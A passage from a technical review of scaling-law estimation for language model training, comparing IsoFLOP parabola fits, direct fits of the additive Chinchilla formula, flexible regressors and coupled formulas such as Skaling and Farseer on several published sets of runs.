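A real IsoFLOP profile is lopsided unless α = β, so the lowest point of a symmetric parabola fitted to it lands slightly to one side of the true minimum. The shift is the same factor at every compute budget, so the exponents a and b come out right but every recommended size is off by that factor. With the Chinchilla values of α and β, the error in the best number of tokens is between 0.3% and 5.1%, depending on how wide a range of sizes each profile covers. With values of about 0.46 and 0.15, it reaches 23%.

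Another error arises when the sizes aren't centred on the minimum, which is hard to avoid because nobody knows the minimum in advance. If the centre drifts as the budget grows, the exponents are wrong too. In the worst of these simulations, the recommended number of tokens was off by 35%.

Czech and colleagues then recovered Meta's Llama 3 data from a published figure. Their parabola fits gave the same exponent as Meta's, 0.537, but a recommended token count about 60% higher than that from a direct fit of the additive formula. If the direct fit is right, a run sized using the parabolas would waste 6.5% of its 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, worth about $1.4 million (90% interval $412,000 to $2.9 million).

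Most of that waste comes from the choice of runs rather than the parabola's shape. In a simulation with a nearly symmetric formula like the one fitted to Llama 3, fitting parabolas wasted only 0.2% of the compute, even with drifting centres. When Czech and colleagues removed the off-centre points and the profiles with hardly any curvature from Meta's data, the two methods gave nearly the same answer. The cost estimate also assumes that the additive formula is correct, as Czech and colleagues acknowledge.

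Still, direct fitting makes better use of the same runs. Under ideal conditions, with equal exponents and perfect centring, the exponents from parabolas had about eight times the variance. In a harder test with noise, unequal exponents and drifting centres, these were the worst errors in a over thousands of simulated experiments:

| Method | Largest error in a |
|---|---|
| Parabolas | 716% |
| Direct fit from one random starting point | 296% |
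| Direct fit as Hoffmann and colleagues described it | 44% |
| Variable projection | 34% |

A careless direct fit can thus be almost as bad as the parabolas. But most problems with direct fitting can be fixed by using many starting points, logarithms or variable projection. A direct fit also gives E, A and B, which the parabolas don't.

### Which runs go into the fit

The choice of runs can change the estimates even when the search finds the best-fitting constants. Li and colleagues refitted several sets of runs with some models removed. When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the estimated best ratio at large budgets was below 18, and when they kept only runs with at least 22, it was above 22. Removing their largest models also shifted the result considerably. Sardana and colleagues had similarly found that α rose from 0.08 to 0.18 when they widened the range of ratios.

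Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a related problem in their own data. They took the runs with the lowest loss at each level of compute and fitted separate lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds. The three lines gave different predictions, and the trend suggested that the best models at very large budgets might be even smaller than they had estimated, but they left this for later work.

A fit by Czech and colleagues supports the same conclusion. To check their software, they fitted the formula to only the 217 recovered Chinchilla runs below 10²¹ operations. Using a Huber loss, they got α = 0.324, β = 0.408 and a = 0.557, compared with a = 0.513 for the 240 runs of Besiroglu and colleagues. For Gopher's compute, the optimum is then 117 billion parameters and 7 tokens per parameter, instead of the 72 billion and 18 given by the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues. Some of the change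 may come from other differences between the two fits, such as the handling of outliers. But a developer who had only the smaller runs would have planned a much larger model. Under the constants from all 240 runs, that model's loss would be only about 0.002 nats above the minimum.

The estimated floor, by contrast, can change substantially when one or two measurements are added. Porian and colleagues fitted a constant plus a power law in compute to the lowest loss at each budget, and got a floor of 2.01 nats. Adding one measurement to the fit lowered the floor to 1.78, and adding two lowered it to 1.68. All three curves came close to the measured loss of a larger test run, at 8 × 10¹⁹ operations. Extended to 10²⁶ operations, the first curve predicts a loss of about 2.24 and the last about 2.03. That difference of 0.2 nats is larger than Chinchilla's reducible loss under the refitted constants.

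## Does it fit as well as general regression and one-variable power laws?

Even with the best five constants, the additive formula leaves some error, and part of it may come from the formula's shape. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the same runs with methods that assume much less about how the loss behaves. General regression methods cut the squared error on held-out runs almost in half, and separate power laws for each model size reduced it further. They therefore advise researchers to stop using the additive formula. Their comparison shows that the formula is inexact, but it tests the formula only inside the range of the data, and developers mostly need it for larger runs.

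### Three ways to fit the Chinchilla runs

Barkeshli and colleagues started from the 245 runs that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered, and left out the same five outliers. They randomly split the other 240 into 192 runs for fitting and 48 for validation, repeated this 20 times, and averaged the mean squared error (MSE). All three methods minimised a Huber loss with a threshold of 0.001, as Hoffmann and colleagues had used.

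The first alternative to the formula was a small neural network that predicts loss from model size and amount of data. It has three layers and a width of 512, which gives it about 264,000 adjustable weights, and it was trained on 192 runs. With so many weights it could in principle memorise those runs, so only its error on the other 48 is informative. Training lasted for at most 5,000 passes over the runs and stopped early if progress stalled. Barkeshli and colleagues then kept the version with the best loss. If they meant the loss on the validation runs, the network's score makes it look slightly better than it is.

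The other rival, kernel regression, predicts the loss of a new run from the runs most similar to it. It measures the similarity of two runs by:

k = exp(−Δn²/2) + exp(−Δd²/2) + exp(−(Δn² + Δd²)/2)

Here Δn and Δd are the differences between the two runs in log N and log D, after rescaling. The prediction is the average loss of the fitted runs plus a weighted sum of these similarities, with one weight for each run. The method assumes that similar runs have similar losses, but it doesn't assume a power law or a floor.

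The network and the kernel method each had about half the validation MSE of the additive formula. Because MSE squares each error, their typical error was a little less than 30% smaller. Barkeshli and colleagues conclude that anyone choosing among the three for prediction should use one of these two.

### A separate curve for each model size

Neither flexible method has constants that a researcher can interpret, as Barkeshli and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore also fitted one-variable power laws, with separate constants for each model size:

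L = E_N + B_N/D^(β_N)

These curves had an MSE of 7.76 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 4.77 × 10⁻⁴ for the additive formula. The typical error was about 0.009 nats instead of 0.022. The data exponent β_N ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6 across model sizes, whereas the additive formula has a single exponent, estimated at 0.367. Without two extreme outliers, the separate exponents had a mean of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.085. Too few of the runs share the same amount of data to fit similar curves of loss against model size.

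The separate curves have many more constants, which could account for a large part of this sixfold improvement, though probably not all of it. Barkeshli and colleagues call the improvement unsurprising for this reason. The Chinchilla study used 50 model sizes, so curves for all of them would have about 150 constants for 240 runs. If the additive formula were exactly right and all the remaining error were random, a rough calculation shows that 150 constants would still make the MSE on the fitted runs about 2.6 times smaller than five would.

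The fitting criteria also differed, which the paper does not discuss. For the one-variable curves, the Huber loss threshold depended on the spread of the losses and was probably large enough to make the fit close to ordinary least squares, which minimises the MSE directly. The additive formula was at a disadvantage when compared by MSE, because its threshold of 0.001 gave large errors little weight in the fit, while the MSE weights them heavily.

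Noise could explain the range of exponents, though Barkeshli and colleagues take it as a sign that β varies with model size. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated β from all 240 runs with a standard error of 0.02. Standard error is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of runs, so it would be about 0.14 for a curve fitted to five runs and 0.08 for one fitted to fifteen. The observed spread of 0.085 is within that range. A steady rise or fall in the exponent with model size would be better evidence that β varies than the spread alone.

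Their own experiments give mixed evidence on this point. They trained two-layer transformers of six widths on educational web pages, and β_N stayed between 0.48 and 0.55. The size exponents, for curves at fixed D, varied more, from 0.29 to 0.46. An additive fit to these runs gave exponents of 0.503 for data and 0.365 for size, close to the averages of the separate curves. In another set of runs, they used maximal update parameterization, a scheme for adjusting initial weights and learning rates to a model's width. The data exponents varied about four times as much in these runs, with a standard deviation of 0.093 around a mean of 0.41.

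The one-variable power-law shape has better support. Barkeshli and colleagues compared each power law with an exponential curve, a + b·e^(−cx), which also has a floor. For the first set of transformers, the exponential's MSE was about 53 times larger than the power law's when D varied and 11 times larger when N varied. Both curves have three constants, so the number of constants can't explain the difference.

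### A larger gap on small transformers

The additive formula did much worse on Barkeshli and colleagues' own runs than on the Chinchilla data. They report that its squared error was 30 to 40 times that of the network and the kernel method, so its typical error was about six times as large.

Part of the contrast with the Chinchilla data probably comes from noise. The recovered Chinchilla losses are accurate only to about 0.01 nats, and no method can predict reading errors. Barkeshli and colleagues had exact losses for their own models, so a flexible method could follow the surface with almost no error. The ratio of 40 therefore depends on how smooth the data are as well as on how badly the formula fits.

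The misfit is still real, but additivity may not be its only cause. On the same transformers, the one-variable power laws were off by about 0.014 nats when D varied and 0.023 when N varied. Since those curves don't assume additivity, a power law plus a floor seems only approximate for models this small.

### Finding the best allocation with a network

A neural network gives no equation for the best model size, so Barkeshli and colleagues search its predictions instead:

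1. They fit the network to the runs and lay out 50 or 100 values of N between the smallest and largest in the data, and the same for D.
2. For a given amount of compute C, they pair each N with D = C/(6N), ask the network for the loss, and keep the pair with the lowest one. They repeat the search over D, which should give the same answer.
3. They do this for many values of C, and fit straight lines to log N and log D against log C. The slopes are the allocation exponents a and b.
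4. They fit the lowest losses with a floor plus a power law in compute, E_C + K/C^γ.

On the Chinchilla data, the answer is close to the one from the additive formula:

| Exponent | Neural network | Additive formula |
|---|---|---|
| Model size, a | 0.482 | 0.513 |
| Training data, b | 0.504 | 0.487 |
| Reducible loss, γ | 0.16 | 0.178 |

Barkeshli and colleagues call this relatively good agreement. The difference in a is about 1.5 times the standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues found for the additive fit. If both methods agreed at the largest IsoFLOP budget, the model sizes they recommend for Gopher's compute, which is 192 times that budget, would differ by about 18%. Under the refitted constants, an 18% error in model size raises the loss by less than 0.001 nats. The two methods therefore lead to nearly the same choice of model size, even though one has almost half the squared error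 of the other.

The agreement is weaker for the two-layer transformers. The network gave a ratio a/b of about 0.94, so a is about 0.48, while the additive fit to the same runs implies a = 0.503/(0.503 + 0.365), or 0.58. With a thousandfold increase in compute, the optimal model size would grow by a factor almost twice as large under the additive fit as under the network. The paper doesn't make this comparison, and nobody trained larger models of this kind to find out which answer is better.

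The search also needs human judgement. Barkeshli and colleagues say they almost always had to cut off the lowest and highest values of C by hand, because the network was less accurate near the edges of the data and the best N or D sometimes lay outside the grid. They chose the network over the kernel method for this task because its curves usually looked more sensible. They also found that nearly all their fitted constants depended on the range they fitted.

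The exponents a and b add up to 0.986, which is another small sign of error. They should add up to exactly 1, because N times D equals C/6 at every point of the search. For the two-layer transformers without embedding parameters, the exponents were 0.742 and 0.386, which add up to 1.13.

### Should developers drop the formula?

Barkeshli and colleagues cite this poorer fit and the formula's weak theoretical basis as reasons for their advice. In the abstract of the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML, they still offered the network as an alternative method but no longer mentioned a critical analysis of earlier fits.

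They do not discuss what a random split measures, which is mostly interpolation. When a researcher picks 48 of 240 runs at random, most of them have neighbours among the other 192, with slightly smaller and slightly larger models or datasets. A developer planning an expensive run needs extrapolation, and a method that interpolates well can extrapolate badly. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) had already argued that researchers should judge scaling laws by extrapolation, because the constants that fit a curve best generally don't extrapolate best. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) follows this principle by leaving out the largest model in each family and predicting its loss from the others.

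Even on the Chinchilla data, the choice of test can reverse a ranking. *Practical Scaling Laws* compares the additive formula with its own eight-constant formula on all 245 recovered runs. When tested on random fifths of the runs, the additive formula had the smaller error, at about 1.7% against 2.8%. When tested on extrapolation to the tenth of the runs that used the most compute, it had the larger error, at 2.3% against 0.8%. The five outliers may have distorted the random test, since the eight-constant formula's error varied from 0.5% to 9% between fifths. A score on random splits is therefore not enough to decide which method a developer should use for a larger run.

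General regression is weak at extrapolation because it doesn't constrain how the loss behaves where there are no runs. Far from all the fitted runs in both size and data, every similarity in the kernel method is close to zero, so it predicts roughly the average loss of the fitted runs, even for a much larger model trained on much more data. The network's prediction approaches a straight line in its inputs, so the predicted loss keeps falling, keeps rising or stays flat, and nothing in the network makes it level off towards a floor. The additive formula may have the wrong floor, but it does predict that the loss will keep falling and gradually level off.

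Barkeshli and colleagues avoid this problem by searching the network only within the range of the data, where it replaces the additive formula. The recovered runs go up to 16 billion parameters and 318 billion tokens, and Chinchilla itself exceeds both. To reach Chinchilla's scale, they would have to extend the simple power laws from the last two steps of their method.

A direct test of a network on larger models comes from Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*. They trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to predict the final loss of a training run from its full settings, including the optimizer, learning rate and batch size as well as N and D. The examples were 3,225 public runs with models of up to 430 million parameters, from two projects called Marin and StepLaw. One version of the network predicted the loss directly.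 Another predicted only the difference between the true loss and an additive formula fitted to the same examples. The table gives the mean absolute errors, in nats, on unseen runs in the same range of sizes and on larger models of up to 1.2 billion parameters:

| Method | Marin, same range | Marin, larger | StepLaw, same range | StepLaw, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive formula | 0.057 | 0.024 | 0.070 | 0.044 |
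| Network alone | 0.013 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.099 |
| Network correcting the formula | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

Within the range of the examples, the network alone was three to four times as accurate as the formula. On larger models, its error was more than six times the formula's on Marin and more than twice the formula's on StepLaw. Combining the network with the formula gave the lowest error in every comparison.

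This comparison differs somewhat from Barkeshli and colleagues'. Zhang and colleagues gave their network information that the additive formula can't use, and many of the runs had poor settings, so the formula was bound to do badly in the first and third columns. The network alone ranked the larger runs in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.96, even though its predicted losses were far off. A developer who only wants to choose between settings might find the network alone useful. To forecast a loss, though, the network needed the additive formula for the general trend.

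None of this means that the formula forecasts well. Li and Maddison found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the test runs grew. The near-equal fits that Mlodozeniec and Frei found also mean that some sets of runs can't determine even five constants. Barkeshli and colleagues criticize the formula for its lack of theory, but that is no reason to prefer a general regressor, which has no theory of learning behind it at all. Their advice is sound for describing a loss surface between existing runs, or for checking how large the formula's errors are there. But they report no test on larger runs in which the network or the kernel method does better than the formula.

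Their comparison also does not show what is wrong with the formula. The two power laws may have the wrong shape, or it may be a mistake to add a function of N to a function of D. Barkeshli and colleagues kept all three similarity terms in their kernel method, but dropping the third could help to separate these possibilities. The first two terms depend on size alone and on data alone, so the method would then fit the sum of two curves that need not be power laws. If this version did as well as the full one, the problem would be the power laws, and if it did much worse, the problem would be additivity.

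## Do model size and training data affect the loss independently?

Model size and training data probably don't affect the loss independently. In most of the recent sets of runs that researchers have checked, extra parameters lower the loss more when there is more training data. No additive formula can capture this interaction. But the interaction is weak in the original Chinchilla runs, and some of it may come from how developers tune each run rather than from size and data.

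### A test that assumes no formula

Four training runs are enough for a rough check of whether model size and data affect the loss independently. A researcher trains a small model and a large one, each once on a small dataset and once on a large one. If the gap between the two models' losses is wider on the large dataset, the large model gains more from extra data, so the effects are not additive.

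The mixed derivative, ∂²L/∂N∂D, is the same comparison for very small changes in N and D. Extra parameters lower the loss, so ∂L/∂N is negative. If the mixed derivative is also negative, ∂L/∂N becomes more negative as D grows, and each extra parameter reduces the loss by more.

Videau and colleagues, who work at Meta, estimated the mixed derivative for the Farseer grid, a public set of 404 runs from *Predictable Scale* (2025). The grid covers 25 model sizes from 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and 55 amounts of data from 1 to 512 billion tokens. The estimate at each point goes like this:

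1. Take the runs nearest to the point, and give closer runs more weight.
2. Fit a quadratic surface to their losses, with x = ln N and y = ln D.
3. Read off the coefficient of xy, which measures how the effect of one variable changes with the other.

The mixed derivative was non-zero across the whole grid and mostly negative. Its size fell roughly as 1/(N^1.1 · D^1.1).

The first derivatives show how strong the interaction is. The benefit of an extra parameter grew as D^0.13, and the benefit of an extra token grew as N^0.07. Both exponents would be zero under an additive formula. With ten times the data, an extra parameter lowers the loss by about 35% more, and with ten times the parameters, an extra token lowers it by about 17% more. These effects compound over a wide range, so an extra parameter lowers the loss more than twice as much at 512 billion tokens as at 1 billion.

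There is a trap in this method. The logarithm of an additive formula isn't additive, and its mixed derivative is negative even though the formula's own is zero. Anyone who works with the logarithm of the loss therefore has to convert the result back:

∂²L/∂N∂D = (L/ND) · [∂²ln L/∂x∂y + (∂ln L/∂x) · (∂ln L/∂y)]

Videau and colleagues write out the conversion for the first derivatives but not for the mixed derivative, so the other evidence that supports the same conclusion is useful.

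Some of that evidence comes from the additive formula's errors. When Videau and colleagues fitted the formula to the Farseer grid, the errors were small in the middle and grew to several percent in the corners where N and D were most unbalanced. Neighbouring corners had errors of opposite sign, so a plot of the errors is shaped like a saddle. Omitting a negative interaction between N and D produces this pattern. The additive formula predicts too low a loss for a small model with a lot of data or a large model with little, and too high a loss when both are small or both are large. Sardana's and Luo's experiments with overtrained models had already shown the error in one corner, where small models are trained on a lot of data.

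### One exponent that couples size and data

Videau and colleagues propose a formula with one more constant, the coupling exponent k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

The Skaling law becomes the additive formula when its outer exponent, k, is 1. Kaplan's formula also has an outer exponent, but it has no loss floor and ties the exponents inside the brackets to the one outside.

To see what k does, write u for the sum in the brackets. The first derivative with respect to N is:

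∂L/∂N = −k · u^(k−1) · αA/N^(α+1)

D now appears in it, through u. Differentiating again with respect to D gives:

∂²L/∂N∂D = k(k−1) · u^(k−2) · αA/N^(α+1) · βB/D^(β+1)

Every factor is positive except k − 1, so the mixed derivative is negative when k is between 0 and 1. For these values of k, u^k is steeper when u is small. More data makes u smaller, so the same cut in the size term lowers the loss by more.

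The OpenEuroLLM runs give a concrete case. Ajroldi and colleagues fitted the Skaling formula to them and got k = 0.41. Their constants give these losses for two model sizes:

| Training tokens | 500 million parameters | 1 billion parameters | Gain from doubling N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 2.604 | 2.524 | 0.080 |
| 50 billion | 2.385 | 2.284 | 0.101 |
| 300 billion | 2.275 | 2.159 | 0.116 |

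The last column is no longer constant: doubling the model is worth 45% more at 300 billion tokens than at 6 billion.

The formula also relates the exponents that Videau and colleagues measured on the Farseer grid to their fitted constants. If the formula holds, the exponent of 0.13 should equal (1−k)β times the data term's share of u, and the exponent of 0.07 should equal (1−k)α times the size term's share. With their fitted values of k = 0.41, α = 0.32 and β = 0.39, the two shares are 0.57 and 0.37, which add up to 0.94 instead of the required 1. The agreement is reasonably good given that they estimated the exponents without the formula, though the exponents and the constants come from the same runs.

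A more obvious way to add an interaction is to keep the sum and append a product term:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/(N^μ · D^ν)

The mixed derivative is then μνG/(N^(μ+1) · D^(ν+1)), which has the same sign as G. To match the measurements, G must be negative. But a negative product term moves up towards zero as N grows, so it raises the loss:

∂L/∂N = −αA/N^(α+1) + μ|G|/(N^(μ+1) · D^ν)

The measured mixed derivative fell as 1/N^1.1, so μ is about 0.1, well below α. The positive part therefore fades more slowly than the negative part as N grows and eventually outweighs it, at a smaller N when data is scarce. Beyond that point, the formula predicts that loss rises with model size. A positive G prevents this but gives the interaction the wrong sign. Ajroldi and colleagues reject the product term for the same reason.

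This argument is about extremes. If μ = α and ν = β, the predicted loss rises with N only when D^β is below |G|/A, which could be less data than anyone would use. However, the formula with these exponents matches the measured rate of decline less well. The argument is a good reason to prefer the Skaling formula for extrapolation, but it doesn't show that a product term would fit existing runs worse.

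### How well it predicts other runs

Videau and colleagues compared the two formulas on four sets of runs. The two main sets were the Farseer grid and SK-Grid, the team's own set of 134 runs with 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters. The other two were 117 Farseer runs on computer code and the 245 Chinchilla runs that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered. From each set, they held out the runs with the largest models, the runs with the most data, and some randomly chosen runs from inside the range. For the two main sets, they also tested the formulas on "far" runs, which were beyond the range in both size and data.

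The table gives the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), with the additive formula's error before the arrow and the Skaling formula's after it:

| Runs | k | Inside the range | Larger models | More data | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | 0.41 | 0.77 → 0.41 | 1.48 → 0.47 | 1.98 → 0.88 | 2.46 → 2.31 |
| SK-Grid | 0.31 | 0.81 → 0.33 | 0.83 → 0.39 | 1.44 → 0.58 | 5.17 → 0.70 |
| Farseer code | 0.77 | 0.28 → 0.24 | 0.93 → 0.67 | 0.60 → 0.26 | – |
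| Original Chinchilla | 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.61 | 1.16 → 1.28 | 0.63 → 0.51 | – |

On the two main grids, the Skaling formula at least halved the error when only size or only data went beyond the fitted range. Farther outside that range, the improvement on SK-Grid was large but based on only three runs, and the improvement on Farseer, based on seven runs, was smaller than the variation between repeated fits.

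The contrast was sharper when Videau and colleagues fitted both formulas only to the cheap edges of the grids, meaning the smallest models with every amount of data and every model size with the least data. An additive formula is easy to test this way, because the edges should determine everything else:

L(large N, large D) = L(large N, small D) + L(small N, large D) − L(small N, small D)

On the far runs, the additive formula's error was 9.8% for Farseer and 14.6% for SK-Grid, compared with 1.5% and 1.2% for the Skaling formula. The edge runs took about a tenth of the full grid's compute for Farseer and a fifth for SK-Grid, so a developer who trusts the Skaling formula could also use much less compute on test runs.

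Another test is closer to how developers plan a large run. Videau and colleagues divided the Farseer runs into 14 groups by tokens per parameter, held out the eight runs in each group that used the most compute, and fitted each formula once to all the remaining runs. The average error was 2.34% for the additive formula and 0.60% for the Skaling formula. A separate power law in compute for each group, with its own floor, had an error of 0.99%. The additive formula's error was largest, at 3.47%, between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter. So its errors also appear when a developer scales up N and D together in ordinary proportions, not just for unusual choices of N and D.

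### Coupling or a misplaced floor?

These comparisons don't show that all of the improvement comes from the interaction, because k also affects how the loss levels off. With unlimited data, the reducible loss falls as 1/N^(αk), so a k below 1 makes it fall more slowly at large scale. The formula can then fit the same runs with a lower floor, E, which fell from 1.75 to 1.14 on SK-Grid and from 0.45 to 0.03 on Farseer. Videau and colleagues don't take the Farseer value to mean that the loss could approach zero, since none of the runs are large enough to distinguish a slow decline from a constant floor.

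They also tried fitting the other constants in both formulas before setting E. They used pairs of runs in which one run had at least as many parameters and tokens as the other, and a lower loss. Subtracting one predicted loss from the other cancels E, so they could fit the other constants to the differences alone. They then chose the value of E that centres the predictions on the measured losses.

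On Farseer, the new method cut the additive formula's far error from 2.46% to 0.79%, below the Skaling formula's error with either method (2.32% and 1.55%). A badly estimated floor therefore caused most of the additive formula's far error there, and k wasn't needed to correct it. But the new method also raised the additive formula's error on larger amounts of data from 1.98% to 2.61%, compared with 0.71% for the Skaling formula. On SK-Grid, the additive formula's far error fell only from 5.17% to 3.67%, while the Skaling formula's fell from 0.70% to 0.41%. A better estimate of the floor improves the additive formula considerably, but it doesn't remove the errors that an interaction would explain.

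### The original Chinchilla runs

The runs behind the 2022 formula give little reason to abandon additivity. The Skaling formula's extra constant, k, had a fitted value of 0.77, with a standard deviation of 0.06 between fits. The strength of the interaction is proportional to 1 − k, so by this measure it is about two fifths as strong as on Farseer. The Skaling formula predicted the loss slightly better than the additive one within the fitted range and for more data, but slightly worse for larger models.

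Noise may be obscuring a stronger interaction. The recovered losses are accurate only to about 0.4%, which is not much less than the average error of about 0.6% that both formulas have inside the range. The runs are also scattered rather than arranged in a grid, so there are fewer comparisons between the same two model sizes at different amounts of data. Alternatively, the interaction may be weaker in these runs. It is also weak in the code runs, where the coupling exponent was 0.77 for the full grid and 0.90 for the edges, but the Skaling formula still predicted held-out code runs better.

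Videau and colleagues suggest that training settings explain part of the difference between datasets. For SK-Grid, they set the learning rate and batch size by rules that depend on both model size and the number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used different rules. Videau and colleagues warn that the interaction may look weaker than it is if the settings are poor throughout a grid.

The learning rate can also make model size and training data appear to interact when they don't. If a rule for setting it works well for balanced runs but badly for unbalanced ones, the unbalanced runs finish with an unnecessarily high loss, which produces the same saddle as a real interaction. We should therefore think of k as describing a training recipe as well as a kind of model and text.

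### Results from other groups

The OpenEuroLLM study is a useful second test because Ajroldi and colleagues tried a range of learning rates and batch sizes for every pair of model size N and amount of data D, and kept the lowest loss. This makes it less likely that a poor rule for choosing those settings created the interaction.

When Ajroldi and colleagues fitted the additive formula, the errors had the same saddle shape. As data increased, the measured loss rose relative to the prediction for small models and fell for large ones. Fitting the Skaling formula gave k = 0.41 with a standard error of 0.03, far from the additive value of 1. This formula predicted the losses of the largest OpenEuroLLM models about three times as accurately as the additive one. Its error was 0.0056 nats, only about twice the standard deviation in loss (0.0027 nats) among five runs of a small model with different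 random seeds. Ajroldi and colleagues tested extrapolation over roughly one order of magnitude and caution that they don't know whether the result holds much further.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple used the formula in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a year and a half before it got its name. They were studying distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the predictions of a "teacher", and needed to predict the losses of teachers trained in the ordinary way. Fitting the formula to 73 such runs gave an outer exponent of 0.452, with a 90% interval of 0.442 to 0.461, and prediction errors of about 1% or less.

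Busbridge and colleagues mention in a footnote that this form fitted and extrapolated significantly better than the additive formula or Kaplan's, but they don't give a detailed comparison. They suspect that maximal update parameterization may be the reason. This is the scheme under which Barkeshli and colleagues' data exponents varied more between model sizes. But it can't fully explain the result, since Ajroldi and colleagues got nearly the same k by tuning the learning rate separately at each size.

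In October 2026, Mlodozeniec and Frei listed four papers that use a coupling exponent. *The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a related result for models that learn to fill in masked text, images and audio. After 262 runs with 1 to 2,000 tokens per parameter, the researchers found the additive formula "insufficient" and used Kaplan's formula with a floor added. The outer exponent was about 0.17, an even stronger coupling. These models don't predict the next token, so the result is weak evidence of how strong the coupling is in ordinary language models.

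Additivity fails most visibly when fresh text is scarce. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million unique tokens. They allowed many passes over the same tokens, and tuned the number of passes, the learning rate and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) for each combination of model size and token count. They then measured how much higher the loss was with 100, 200 or 300 million tokens than with 400 million. This gap grew steadily with model size instead of staying constant, as additivity would require. A small model can't make full use of even 100 million tokens, so it gains little from more.

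Xu and colleagues fitted their runs with a formula that has the same shape as the Skaling formula but ties some of its exponents together:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+τ)))^(τ/ρ)

U is the number of unique tokens, and the outer exponent τ/ρ plays the same role as k. The formula has five constants, as many as the additive one, so extra constants can't explain its better fit. Its root-mean-square error was 0.008, against 0.027 for the additive formula. When the runs with 400 million tokens were left out and predicted from the rest, the errors were 0.006 and 0.031. A separate set of runs from another group gave a similar gap, 0.008 against 0.040. The main grid had only 20 runs, though, and with so much repetition the results may not carry over to models trained on each token only once.

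### The same algebra with a different answer

Coupling doesn't change the condition for the best model size. The loss is an increasing function of the sum in the brackets, so the smallest sum still gives the smallest loss. The best allocation therefore satisfies α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β as before, which doesn't involve k.

The recommendation can still change a great deal, because fitting k changes A, B, α and β. On Farseer, the additive formula gives a nearly constant best ratio of tokens to parameters, growing as C^0.03, while the Skaling formula gives a ratio that falls as C^−0.11. Videau and colleagues checked these results by locating the optimum without either formula. At the best allocation, a 1% increase in parameters lowers the loss as much as a 1% increase in tokens, so they estimated both effects directly from the runs and looked for the points where they were equal. Two ways of estimating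 the effects gave ratios that fell as C^−0.14 and C^−0.15, much closer to the Skaling formula's result.

For a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the additive formula puts the best ratio at about 380 tokens per parameter, while the Skaling formula and the direct estimates put it between 20 and 40. If the Skaling formula is right, a rough calculation with its rounded constants suggests that training at 380 would raise the loss by about 3%, and that a developer using the better ratio could match that higher loss with about 40% less compute.

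Neither number is reliable enough to plan a run from. Videau and colleagues describe this budget as one order of magnitude beyond the data, but it is about 5,000 times the compute of the largest run in the grid. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that additive fits of nearly equal quality could disagree enormously at 300 times the largest run, and adding a sixth constant is unlikely to make the extrapolation more certain. Within the range of the data, the formulas disagree less, but the disagreement is better supported. The reported exponents imply that, at the compute of the largest run, the additive formula recommends roughly 290 tokens per parameter and the alternatives recommend between 50 and 140.

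Nor does coupling imply that the best ratio falls with scale. Under either formula, the ratio changes as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), so its direction depends on which inner exponent is larger:

| Runs | k | α | β | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.39 | Falls as C^−0.11 |
| Busbridge and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.43 | Falls as C^−0.03 |
| SK-Grid | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.63 | Rises as C^0.07 |
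| OpenEuroLLM | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.35 | Rises as C^0.17 |

With a thousand times the compute, the best ratio would halve for Farseer and triple for OpenEuroLLM. Videau and colleagues attribute the difference between their two grids to the data and the model design. Parameter counting may matter too, since Ajroldi and colleagues include embeddings and Busbridge and colleagues don't. Earlier work on Kaplan's exponents showed how much that choice can affect α.

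For some model families, coupling the model-size and data terms barely changes the recommended number of training tokens per parameter. With Busbridge and colleagues' constants, the coupled formula gives about 15 at Gopher's compute budget, close to the 18 from the refitted additive formula.

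## Do more elaborate formulas predict larger training runs better?

More elaborate formulas sometimes predict larger runs better, but not dependably. Some formulas with eight or nine constants have predicted large held-out runs several times more accurately than the additive formula. When a different group refitted one of these formulas, it often did worse than the additive one. Extra constants help when they describe a real pattern in the runs and a search can find good values for them. Even then, they don't determine the true loss floor, because formulas that fit the same runs well can give very different floors.

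### A data term that changes with model size

The Farseer formula, which *Predictable Scale* introduced in June 2025, lets the whole curve of loss against data depend on the model's size:

L = F(N) + B(N)/D^β(N)

F(N) is the loss that a model of size N would reach with unlimited data. B(N) and β(N) set the size and the exponent of the data term, which the additive formula treats as fixed numbers. Each of the three functions has the form exp(p·N^q + r), with its own p, q and r, so there are nine constants. The fitted functions are:

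- F(N) = exp(−0.021 · N^0.169 − 0.091)
- B(N) = exp(88.01 · N^−0.1 − 6.287)
- β(N) = exp(−0.124 · N^0.123 + 0.424)

These constants predict the loss in bits per character. For a given text and tokenizer, that is a fixed multiple of the loss in nats per token, so percentage errors are the same in either unit. The printed constants are rounded, but they give approximate losses:

| Parameters | F(N) | β(N) | Loss at 10 billion tokens | Loss at 100 billion tokens | Gain from the extra data |
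|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 million | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.595 | 0.559 | 0.036 |
| 1 billion | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.545 | 0.499 | 0.046 |
| 6.4 billion | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.505 | 0.447 | 0.058 |

The last column would be constant under the additive formula. Instead, larger models gain more from extra data, which is consistent with the interaction described in the previous section. β(N) falls with size, so a larger model's data term shrinks by a smaller percentage, but it starts out so much larger that the absolute reduction is greater.

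The Farseer team built the formula from differences between runs, in four steps:

1. For each model size, they took pairs of runs in which one had √2 times as much data as the other, and subtracted the losses. This cancels F(N).
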